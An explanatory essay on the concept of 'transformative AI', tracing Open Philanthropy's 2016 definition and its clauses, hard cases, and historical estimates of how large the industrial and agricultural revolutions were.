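# Transformative AI: a threshold set by the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and its use in ranking risks

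## The term, the funder that coined it and the ideas behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, published the term in this sense in May 2016. Its staff wanted a name for the AI developments that mattered most to their funding decisions. Researchers and forecasters elsewhere have since adopted the term, often rewording the definition.

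The definition classifies AI by its consequences, whereas the better-known labels for advanced AI classify it by ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the intellectual tasks people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A laboratory could in principle test whether a system meets either of these *ability thresholds* before anybody outside has used it. Transformative AI has an *impact threshold*, which depends on how much the world changes, whatever the system is like. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on a site for AI safety researchers, makes the same contrast and lists the global economy, state power and international security among the areas where the effects would show.

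Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Biologists similarly call a plant invasive because of what happens to the landscape around it, which they can't determine from its anatomy alone. A highly capable AI system is therefore not transformative if it never leaves the laboratory and changes nothing. A system with large gaps in its abilities may still qualify if the few things it does well matter enough.

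### From human-level tasks to historical change

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent only in June 2017, so its early work on AI appeared on GiveWell's website.

That work began with what AI systems might be able to do. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow overview", a review on which staff spend a fixed amount of time before deciding whether to look further. It opened with the possibility that people would this century build systems that could efficiently perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform". For timing, the staff consulted surveys of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do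 most human jobs about as well as an ordinary person.

In the same survey, GiveWell's staff noted that a narrower AI might only analyse scientific papers and propose experiments, with no skill at strategy or persuasion. It might still change the world so much that the risks looked quite different before anyone had built a fully general system. A funder that used human-level generality as its threshold would overlook such a system, however much it changed the world.

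Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had been slow to take up AI risk as a cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled initially guessing that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry and simply weren't bothering to argue. One possible reason was the difference between a tool, which gives people answers to act on, and an agent, which pursues its own goals. Karnofsky gave up the guess after getting to know machine learning researchers, seeing how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

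Two posts by Karnofsky followed in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), dated 6 May, defined transformative AI, added a longer definition covering three kinds of system that would qualify, and put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the 2015 survey, announced that the risks of AI would be a major priority for the organisation that year and gave the reasons.

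The definition came from trying to judge how much was at stake in different causes. In its work on US policy, the funder had considered reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes needed a larger scale of comparison. He proposed starting from "the most significant developments in history" and asking whether anything in a given cause could compare. The answer would usually be no, including for most of the issues the organisation already worked on. But if a possible development could compare, ignoring it would be a mistake, even if it was unlikely.

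AI might bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution in either of two ways. AI systems might outperform people across a wide range of jobs and so remake the economy. Or they might contribute so much to science and engineering, in one field or many, that some other world-changing technology arrived far sooner than expected. One of Karnofsky's examples of the second route is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. This is almost the same as the narrow system that had fit poorly in the 2015 survey, and the new term covered it. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence, partly because a broader definition could be met in more ways.

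Karnofsky also used history to argue that nobody should dismiss another transition of this size as unprecedented or impossible. Two have happened in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and people brought both about largely by finding and spreading new technologies and ideas. The argument seems right, but two cases are a very small sample, and we can't infer from them whether AI in particular will cause a third, or when. Karnofsky based the 10% figure mainly on long discussions with a few technical advisers, with expert surveys in support.

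The same question can be asked about developments other than AI. The first post also lists a much deeper command of human biology, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and large shifts in geopolitics or cultural values. Karnofsky doubted that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the following 20 years, with pandemics as the major exception. He added that fast progress in AI could bring several of them forward at once.

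Nearly two decades earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had modelled world economic output as a succession of hunting, farming and industry, each growing far faster than the one before, and asked whether a still faster era could follow (*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson 1998). Karnofsky knew the paper, at least later on. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls it the main attempt he knows of to explore a further "growth mode". But Hanson compared the eras only by the growth of output. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 of "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization" without specifying a quantity to measure, so his definition covers more and is harder to apply.

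### The two revolutions, and a lesser kind of change

The agricultural revolution, or Neolithic revolution, was the change from hunting and gathering to farming. It began around 12,000 years ago, after the last ice age, when people in West Asia started to domesticate plants and animals. People elsewhere did the same independently at various times over the following millennia. Farming could feed many more people from a given area and required them to stay in one place, which led to villages and later to cities, states and writing.

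The industrial revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Manufacturers moved production from hand tools to machines and from homes and workshops to factories, and drew more and more of their power from coal and steam. The change spread to continental Europe and North America in the nineteenth century and to much of the rest of the world after that. Earlier gains in output had mostly supported a larger population at much the same standard of living, but after the industrial revolution income per person rose and kept rising.

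Karnofsky called this estimate of the two revolutions "relatively uncontroversial among people who have studied the matter" in a footnote to the first post, on Open Philanthropy's website. Their dates are not clear-cut. In Hanson's preferred model, farming overtook hunting in the world economy only around 4900 BC, thousands of years after the first crops. People living through the early part of such a transition could easily fail to notice it.

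Three years after the first posts, Luke Muehlhauser, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), a short note to correct the many readers who took "industrial revolution" to mean something smaller than intended. He reported that most people who met the definition without knowing the funder's work misunderstood it, and understandably so. Business and policy writers often describe AI as part of a "fourth industrial revolution", counting earlier waves of new technology as the second and third. That phrase typically denotes a far smaller change than the one the definition refers to, which began in eighteenth-century Britain.

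Economists call technologies such as electricity, the steam engine and the computer *general purpose technologies*. These keep improving, come into wide and varied use, and spur further inventions in the industries that adopt them. AI could fit this description and still fall well short of the 2016 threshold, since a technology can reach every industry without changing the general course of economic and social life beyond recognition. Conversely, an AI system useful for only one branch of science would hardly be general purpose, but it would count as transformative if that branch led to a change as large as the one farming brought.

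### How the funder compares causes

So extreme a category was useful to the funder because of how it chose grants. Its basic tool was *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), published a month before the AI posts, compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 is also 500, the two grants have the same expected value, and a funder that considers only expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

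*Hits-based giving* means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, as venture capitalists do. Open Philanthropy was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the possible gain was large enough. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) research event in New York, Karnofsky described a philanthropist who makes ten big bets, fails "miserably and even comically" on nine, and does well overall because of the tenth. The favourite precedent is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution and which many credit with saving about a billion people from starvation.

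Multiplying a small probability by an enormous benefit can make nearly anything look worthwhile, and the probability is usually a guess. The funder's staff have become more explicit about this danger. *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, keeps the example of the two grants but adds that staff suspect their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than not. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to prefer the lower-risk option, even when the riskier one looks better on paper.

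The funder chooses between causes using three criteria as stand-ins for expected value per dollar. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, *neglectedness* is how little others are spending on it, and *tractability* is how much additional money would help. Coefficient Giving (2025) illustrates them with lead poisoning, which accounts for around a million deaths a year. Before the funder and its partners set up a dedicated fund, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem. It can also be reduced cheaply. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

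The historical comparison that defines transformative AI bears directly on importance but hardly at all on neglectedness or tractability. An AI system that remade civilisation would deeply affect nearly everybody, so the category scores high on importance by definition. Neglectedness depended on how much others were spending. In 2015 GiveWell found two small institutes working on the future risks of AI with about $1 million a year each, a couple of newer organisations, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile.

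The remaining idea is *global catastrophic risk*, a risk of harm large enough to damage human civilisation as a whole, up to extinction. A severe pandemic is the usual example. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were not catastrophes of this kind, and the definition of transformative AI does not require it to be one. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to be mostly good for the world, but saw risks from people misusing it to gain power and from accidents with systems pursuing badly specified goals. He thought the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI.

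### The term since 2016

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had worked mainly with Good Ventures and now wanted to advise many donors, so it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join. The name of one fund keeps the 2016 term "transformative AI". That fund supports technical safety research, AI policy work and training people for both, according to ResearchConnect's notice for grant applicants, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

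Definitions of transformative AI have varied. Open Philanthropy, in a guide to its staff's writings on AI, described it as systems that could equal or exceed human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. This brings back the ability threshold that Karnofsky had left out. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared Karnofsky's definition with three later ones. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another places transformative AI somewhere between narrow systems and superintelligence. They judged all four somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's was among the more specific because it names the revolutions, but they found it unclear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to.

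Their complaint raises the question of whether the threshold is well defined, meaning that informed people who agreed on the facts about some future change would also agree on whether it had crossed the threshold. The funder used the category to help decide which dangers deserved its money and its staff's time. Even if the threshold is well defined, it is not obvious that the size of a transition, which may be mostly good, is a sound reason to rank its risks above others.

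## The 2016 definition clause by clause

Karnofsky gave two definitions in the post of 6 May 2016. The short one, which he offered "roughly and conceptually", is the familiar one: the AI must "precipitate" a change that is "comparable to (or more significant than)" either of the two revolutions. He thought it left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a longer definition to show what he would and wouldn't include. Under the longer one, an AI development is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions, which Karnofsky left unnamed:

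- *The research condition.* AI systems could perform, without human help, every function that human scientists would need to perform in developing some other technology, and people eventually come to regard that technology as the main driver of a transition of the required size.
- *The work condition.* AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages. They could do so without human help and for about what it costs to employ people.
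- *The direct condition.* A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is itself the main driver of such a transition.

Readers can easily miss the longer definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for instance, quote only the short one when they compare Karnofsky's wording with others'. But Karnofsky used the longer one in the rest of the post wherever detail mattered, including in the 20-year forecast.

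### The key words

To precipitate a change is to bring it on. AI that precipitates a transition need not carry out most of it, and the transition need not be complete, or even far along, when the AI appears. Muehlhauser read the word this way in 2019. He explained that Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily expect an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution to happen within the forecast period, but saw a decent chance that AI would by then have made one more or less inevitable.

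"Comparable" applies to either revolution, so the less significant of the two sets the threshold, and "more significant than" removes any upper limit. Karnofsky compares only significance, so a transition could qualify without raising anyone's income, or even if it were a disaster. He gives no rule for weighing a small effect on everyone against a large effect on a few, although the funder's criterion of importance includes both how many people are affected and how much. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's complaint that "comparable" is unclear applies most strongly to this omission. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky later describes transformative AI even more loosely, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", without mentioning either revolution.

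"Unaided" appears in the research and work conditions and refers to what AI systems could do alone, regardless of how people use them. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working with such systems, and that the two together might be faster than either alone. He included the word to distinguish these systems from those of 2016, which could help with research but couldn't carry it out. Without it, a statistics package that every laboratory relied on might have counted as transformative AI.

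The research condition also depends on what people "ultimately" and "widely" credit, which is a matter of opinion at some unspecified later date. The credit goes to the technology that the AI could develop, so a judge would have to establish both that the AI was capable of developing the technology and that the technology drove the transition. Nobody could establish the second when the AI was finished.

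The work condition has a cost clause because few employers would replace a clerk with a machine that costs $10 million a year. In a footnote to the post on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky says that AGI or superintelligence could fail to meet the longer definition only if it cost too much. He calls this a "fairly minor discrepancy", since computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

Karnofsky also fixed the list of tasks as it stood in 2016. When machines take over a task, people move to other work. If the list changed every year, AI would have to catch up with whatever people were still doing, and it might never reach half, however much had changed. For example, most people worked on the land before industrialisation, but the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2018) reports that farming employed only 3% of workers in developed countries in 2017.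 Tractors and harvesters therefore do a large part of all human work if the list is the jobs of 1750, but only the work of a small occupation if it is today's jobs in those countries.

### Ability and later history

The work condition depends only on what the AI can do. An evaluator with a list of tasks, a table of wages and the price of running the system could in principle check it before anyone outside the laboratory had used the AI. Karnofsky wanted a category based on impact, but he included this ability threshold because he thought AI this broad would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also thought it would probably far surpass people in some areas and so meet one of the other conditions.

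The direct condition depends only on what happens in the world, while the research condition also depends on what the AI is able to do. Read literally, the research condition requires that the AI *could* develop the technology and that the technology changes the world, but not that the AI developed it. If human engineers invented a power source that remade civilisation, an idle AI system that could have invented it alone would meet the condition, which Karnofsky presumably didn't intend.

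He acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do most of the world's work cheaply but every government banned it, it would meet the longer definition without bringing about a transition. Conversely, if AI did 95% of the work of research almost instantly but needed people for the remaining 5%, research could go up to 20 times faster, since people would have only a twentieth of the old work to do. That might well bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, yet the AI would fail the research condition because it needs human help.

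Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the longer definition would "quite likely" meet the short one, but he did not claim the reverse. The longer definition is therefore best read as a list of signs that an AI development would probably meet the short one, and it leaves out some developments that the short one covers.

### Jobs and wages in about 2016

The work condition is the easiest to quantify. It contains two very different tests joined by "and/or", so passing either is enough.

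The world had about 3.25 billion workers in 2016. That total follows from the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2017), which counts 1.4 billion people working on their own account or for their families, or 42.9% of all workers. The same calculation for developed countries gives about 575 million workers, or 18% of the total.

Because pay is so concentrated, an AI could pass the wage test while able to do only about 11% of the world's jobs. According to the ILO's *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* (2019), the best-paid tenth of workers received 48.9% of the world's pay in 2017 and the lowest-paid half received 6.4%. An AI that could do everything the best-paid tenth do could therefore do work that earns just under half of all wages. The workers ranked immediately below that tenth earn more than the world average, so adding roughly another 1% of workers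 would bring the total above half.

An AI that could do the jobs of only the lowest-paid workers, just over half of the total, would pass the jobs test, but those jobs account for little more than 6.4% of all pay. Karnofsky's prediction of a major economic transformation seems less secure in this case, although the change could be enormous for the billion and a half people whose livelihoods the AI threatened.

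AI wouldn't really take over the world's jobs in order from highest paid to lowest, because pay depends on place as well as on task. A bus driver in Oslo earns many times what a bus driver in Lagos earns for similar work, and an AI that could drive a bus might do both jobs. It is more realistic to divide the world's work into what somebody can do at a computer and what requires a body in a particular place. The share of workers who could work from home is a rough proxy for the first group. *Working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a VoxEU article by ILO researchers, used a survey of labour market experts around the world to estimate that share at 18%. The figure was 27% in high-income countries, 17% in middle-income countries and 13% in low-income ones.

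Software that could do everything those people do would cover 18% of jobs, far short of a majority. It would cover half of wages only if the 18% earned on average about 4.6 times as much as everybody else. Office workers in rich countries earn far more than the typical worker worldwide, but the 18% also includes clerks and teachers in poor countries, who don't. My guess is that software alone would fall somewhat short of half of wages, and that reaching half would also require automating some of the better-paid physical work in rich countries, such as driving or nursing. Software alone would still come much closer to passing the wage test than the jobs test.

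Farming makes the jobs test harder to pass. It accounted for about 29% of the world's jobs in 2016, according to the ILO estimates in IndexMundi's *World* tables. In the poorest countries the share was just under 70% in 2017. An AI that could do no farm work would have to do about 70% of all other jobs to reach half of the total. Those other jobs include building, factory work and selling in shops, so AI could hardly pass the test without capable robots.

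The robots would also have to be very cheap. UN News' *Pay packet inequality growing worldwide, says new UN report* gives monthly earnings of about $7,500 for the 300 million best-paid workers and about $200 for nearly half of the world's workers. A machine that cost $2,000 a month would be much cheaper than a worker in the first group but ten times as expensive as one in the second. Karnofsky's "minor discrepancy" over cost may be minor for office work, where the main expense is computing, but it looks much larger for a robot competing with a farm labourer on $200 a month. AI could therefore pass the wage test well before the jobs test, and since either is enough, the wage test is probably the one that matters.

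These results depend on what Karnofsky meant by "wages" and "full-time jobs", neither of which he explained. The pay figures above include the self-employed. Among wage workers alone, the best-paid tenth receive nearly 38% of the total, according to the ILO's *Is wage inequality decreasing globally?*, a summary of its wage report for 2024–25. If "wages" means only the pay of these workers, AI would have to do work further down the pay scale to reach half. If "full-time jobs" exclude farming one's own land or helping in a family business, the jobs test leaves out much of the world's farming and becomes easier to pass. The gap between the tests would shrink in both cases, though I doubt it would close.

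### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory builds AI that can do nearly every job cheaply, and then locks it away. The system is transformative under the work condition, which requires only the ability, but not under the short definition, because it has changed nothing. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* reports that the forecasting group Epoch added "if deployed widely" to its own definition to handle this case. An unused system then counts because of the effects it would have. Karnofsky didn't choose between the two answers. The work condition is more useful for a funder that wants safety research finished in time, since somebody could steal the system or release it the following week.

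One of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI is a system that accelerates progress in "particular, highly important areas of science" while remaining limited elsewhere. Such a system satisfies the short definition if the resulting technology changes the world enough. But the longer definition's research condition requires the AI to be able to do all of the scientists' work on that technology. AI that made human biologists ten times as productive, but was useless without them, would fail. It would also fail the direct condition, because a new medicine or crop isn't a technology built around AI. So the longer definition excludes some of the systems that Karnofsky gave as reasons for having the term.

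If biologists would have made the same discovery 15 years later without the AI, the AI has only brought it forward. Karnofsky seems to have thought that this could be enough, since he described one route to a transition as a "dramatic, possibly unexpected acceleration" in the development of some other technology. He didn't say how many years would count as dramatic, but the threshold surely lies between a month and a century.

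Neither definition requires one program to do everything, and Karnofsky wrote of "AI systems" in the plural. Convergence Analysis likewise allows for transformation through very capable narrow systems or sets of AI services. Ten thousand programs that each did one task could therefore meet the work condition together. However, Karnofsky's argument that such AI would probably be transformative relied on "an AI with such broad abilities" being far better than people at some things. There is much less reason to expect that of a collection of programs that are each merely adequate. If people have to carry the work from one program to the next, it is also unclear whether the collection as a whole counts as unaided.

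**AI as one cause among several.** The research and direct conditions both require the relevant technology to be the "most significant driver" of the transition. This means the largest single cause, which can account for well under half of the transition. An AI technology that accounted for 30% would qualify if no other cause accounted for more than 20%. It would not qualify if cheap energy accounted for 35%, unless AI systems could have developed the cheap energy themselves, in which case they might qualify under the research condition.

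Probably nobody could calculate such percentages. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the industrial revolution was due to the engines and how much to the coal. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* reviews historical work that traces periods of rapid change to clusters of technologies, which makes it even harder to pick out a single main driver.

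The short definition doesn't mention shares. Reading "precipitates" to mean only that the transition wouldn't have happened without AI is too loose, because electricity and many other things would also meet that test in any transition AI might bring about. A stricter reading would require AI to have set off the change or made it so large. Karnofsky's longer definition suggests something like the stricter reading, but he didn't spell it out.

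**Surveillance that makes one dictatorship permanent.** Karnofsky lists surveillance as a possible AI-centred driver, but says that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance would count depends on "the details of how it played out". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone discuss a similar case. They think mass surveillance might irreversibly change authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent, but they still place it "far short" of Karnofsky's threshold.

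They distinguish how long a change lasts from how much it changes. They call a change *practically irreversible* if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has happened. They treat this as necessary for transformation at any level, but it clearly isn't sufficient. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard, is one of their examples of *lock-in*, in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change. A permanent dictatorship in one small country would be far worse than an awkward keyboard, but most of the world might go on much as before. A permanent dictatorship over the whole world would almost certainly be transformative.

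Cases in between are harder to classify. Karnofsky described the two revolutions as permanent changes in the nature of civilisation, so both permanence and breadth seem to matter, but he never says whether enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, if a regime rules 50 million people for 10,000 years, more people could live under it in total than are alive today. Someone who adds up the effects over all future generations might call that comparable to the industrial revolution, but someone who looks for a change in how people live everywhere would not.

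**AI that causes human extinction.** Karnofsky's list of other developments that might be transformative in principle includes global catastrophic risks, particularly pandemics and the worst outcomes of climate change. If those can be transformative, extinction caused by AI surely can be, though "transition" may seem a strange word for the end of humanity. Extinction would be "more significant than" either revolution on almost any view. An AI that designed a pathogen that killed everybody would, absurdly, fail the research condition, because nobody would be left to credit the pathogen with anything. Autonomous weapons that killed everybody would meet the direct condition, which doesn't depend on credit.

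The AI need not be very capable. Suppose an automated warning system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles and sets off a nuclear war that nobody survives. The system precipitated the change in the ordinary sense of the word, so it seems to satisfy the short definition, even though it could not do a scientist's job or almost any other. It would probably fail the direct condition, because the nuclear weapons would be the main driver of the catastrophe.

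## The size of the two revolutions and the smaller transformations below them

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, but he doesn't say in his 2016 posts how big that revolution was. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, comparing human well-being before and after industrialisation using whatever estimates scholars had made for the past three thousand years. The study grew out of an investigation for Open Philanthropy, but he did much of it in his own time and offers the conclusions as personal guesses.

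### Six measures over three thousand years

Muehlhauser started from a list of things that make a life go well: happiness, health, income, good relations with other people, and the power to live as one wants, which he divided into energy, technology and political freedom. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social relations, because researchers have measured them only recently. For the rest, he used life expectancy at birth, income per head, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. He charted all six from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE and compared how they changed before 1760 with how they changed after 1800.

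Average life expectancy worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years for nearly the whole pre-industrial period. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial high. Income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800. It then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

The energy figures come from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated how much energy people captured as food, fuel and raw materials. Morris covered only the leading regions of the West and the East at each date, and Muehlhauser suspects that a world average would rise less steeply. In charts of these estimates from the Hoover Institution (2023), all values up to 1500 are below 35,000 kilocalories per person per day. Morris's estimate for the United States in 2000 is about 230,000.

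Morris also scored war-making capacity, on a scale that gives the West of 2000 250 points. No army before 1600 reaches 0.2. War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser defends it as a stand-in for technology in general. A society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can do the same with passengers and goods, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser too.

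Before industrialisation, nearly everybody lived in extreme poverty, defined in Muehlhauser's main series as living on less than a dollar a day. Today under 10% of people live in extreme poverty, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Only 0.69% of the world's people lived in democracies in 1800.

All six lines bend sharply upwards soon after 1800. The fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Scientific Revolution, which history books cover at length, have little or no visible effect on the chart.

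Muehlhauser's example of a smaller change is a universal cure for cancer, which would add only 2.83 years to average life expectancy in the United States. It would add less elsewhere, because people in poorer countries more often die of something else first. That is about a thirteenth of the 36-year gain, and the cure would do little for energy use or political freedom. He concludes that the effects of possible future developments may differ by orders of magnitude. This seems right, although the gap in life expectancy alone is only a little over one order of magnitude. He also concludes that AI able to automate most human labour would very probably matter vastly more than the cure, but he gives no estimate of the AI's effects.

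### How flat was the flat part?

The contrast depends as much on the long flat stretch before 1800 as on the rise after it, but scholars know far less about the earlier period. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew smooth, slowly rising lines to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracy begins in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year, which he admits is somewhat inaccurate.

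The income figures come from the economist Brad DeLong, who had no direct records for most of the period. Hanson explains that DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, because before industry people mostly turned extra output into more surviving children. On this *Malthusian* view, incomes always drift back towards subsistence. A method that assumes this will tend to show flat incomes whether or not they were flat.

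Other datasets offer little independent support. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two attempts to estimate long-run world income that came close to best practice, DeLong's and one begun by the economist Angus Maddison. Both rely heavily on the same 1978 reference work for their early population figures.

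The steep part also depends on a large judgment. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, and so "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth since then by four. If Muehlhauser's figures include this multiplier, as their very low starting point suggests, the rise from 200 to 6,539 would be about 8-fold without it, rather than about 33-fold. That is still far more than the roughly twofold range of the previous three thousand years, so the finding holds, but its exact size is unreliable.

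*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, a blog reply to Muehlhauser, raises a different worry. Anything that grows by a steady percentage looks flat for a long time and then seems to explode, at a point that depends on the scale of the chart. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion because it shows steady percentage growth as a straight line, and the bend after 1800 is still there. The reply's other objection is harder to answer: errors get larger further back in time, so slow early progress might simply be invisible.

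### Which industrial revolution?

Muehlhauser used the same chart in his 2019 note to correct readers who had a "fourth industrial revolution" in mind. It shows the transition after the first industrial revolution as much larger than the supposed second and third, and larger than the two world wars.

People who number industrial revolutions in this way usually divide the past 250 years into waves of technology, so AI need only be the next wave to count as another revolution. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes one such division, by Robert Ayres, into five waves. Coal replaced water power from about 1770, and steam came to textiles and railways from 1825. Steel, electricity and the telephone followed from 1860, synthetic materials and electronics from 1930, and the merging of computers with telecommunications from 1980. Ayres treats the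 first two waves together as the first industrial revolution.

But the first industrial revolution is hard to separate from the later ones in Muehlhauser's figures. Income per head had reached only 300 by 1850, two decades after the revolution in Britain is usually said to have ended. It roughly tripled over the nineteenth century and then rose nearly tenfold in the twentieth. Average life expectancy worldwide more than doubled after 1900. Most of the change on the chart happened while electricity, modern chemistry and computers were spreading, and the first industrial revolution is much larger than the later ones only if those gains are credited to it.

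Muehlhauser suggests that industry took time to spread beyond western Europe, and that even in Britain decades passed before most people lived better. If the early factories made these later changes more or less inevitable, they *precipitated* them in the sense of the 2016 definition. But anyone who judges AI by the same standard must credit it with all its consequences over the next two centuries, which nobody can measure when it arrives. Counting only what had happened worldwide by 1830 would set the threshold far lower than Karnofsky or Muehlhauser intended.

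### The slow start in England

Economic historians have argued for decades about when growth began. The traditional answer was around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the industrial revolution, which implied that Britain was already fairly rich by the mid-eighteenth century. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later found slow growth in income per person going back to 1270.

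Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, approached the question through wages and population, which are among the best-recorded facts about the English economy from 1250 to 1870. They wanted to estimate *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of land, labour and capital don't explain. The simplest version of their model is:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

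Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. α measures how strongly crowding on the land pushes wages down. If α were one half, for example, halving the workforce would raise wages by about 41% with no change in productivity. In logarithms, productivity growth equals wage growth plus α times workforce growth.

They could estimate α from the plague because it killed people for reasons unrelated to wages. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Better technology would have raised wages at any given population, so productivity must have grown very little in those three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

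Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade, or only half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860. In their full model, much of the faster growth of output during the industrial revolution came from the use of coal in steam engines. Producing energy then no longer took up much land, so the fixed supply of land held the economy back less. Wages stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a period historians call Engels' Pause, and in the model this resulted from rapid population growth.

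Estimates of English productivity growth differ. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, which is rather implausible. Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 96% between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen estimated a rise of 162% over the same period for farming alone. On any of these estimates, someone watching English wages in 1800 would have had little reason to suspect that the largest economic change in recorded history was under way.

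The early start also makes it harder to identify what caused the growth. If productivity began to grow around 1600, possible causes include the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, wider trade, and the printing press and the literacy it encouraged. The factories might then be one stage of a longer process. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of all six bends, but calls the assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove.

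Slavery illustrates the difficulty. Muehlhauser thought the share of people not enslaved would be the best measure of political freedom, but he gave up on estimating it. It might have followed a quite different path from the six measures on the chart. Slavery had declined in northern Europe centuries before factories appeared, while within Africa it peaked in the 1850s and 1860s. Britain then pressed abolition on much of the world with its diplomats and navy. Industry surely helped to pay for the navy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the British wanted slavery to end.

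### Was it an improvement?

The chart doesn't include happiness, which many people would say matters most. Muehlhauser thinks the evidence on it is mixed. People who now live in conditions like those of the pre-industrial world report much lower well-being than most others. But people also get used to their circumstances, so a medieval farmer who had never seen anything better may have been about as content as an office worker today.

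Farming poses a bigger problem for any reading of "comparable" based on well-being. Muehlhauser left the agricultural revolution out of his comparison because it mostly happened before recorded history. Karnofsky reviewed the available evidence in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* and guessed that farming made the average person's life noticeably worse. He thinks that before farming, between half and all of humanity lived in mobile bands with little formal hierarchy. Farmers stayed put, and settled societies tended to have rulers and often slaves. He also estimates, with much hesitation, that the rate of violent death about doubled.

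He found no clear compensation for the average person. Children seem to have died about as often as before. Men before farming were roughly 1.60 to 1.68 metres tall, and European men of later centuries were hardly taller. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, a course outline for graduate students, that those who took up farming became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal".

Karnofsky says he could easily change his mind. Studies of ancient skeletons suggest that people before farming lived only about 20 years on average, while present-day hunter-gatherers live about 35. If the skeleton estimates are right, farming may have lengthened lives after all. He is also unsure how many early foragers were mobile.

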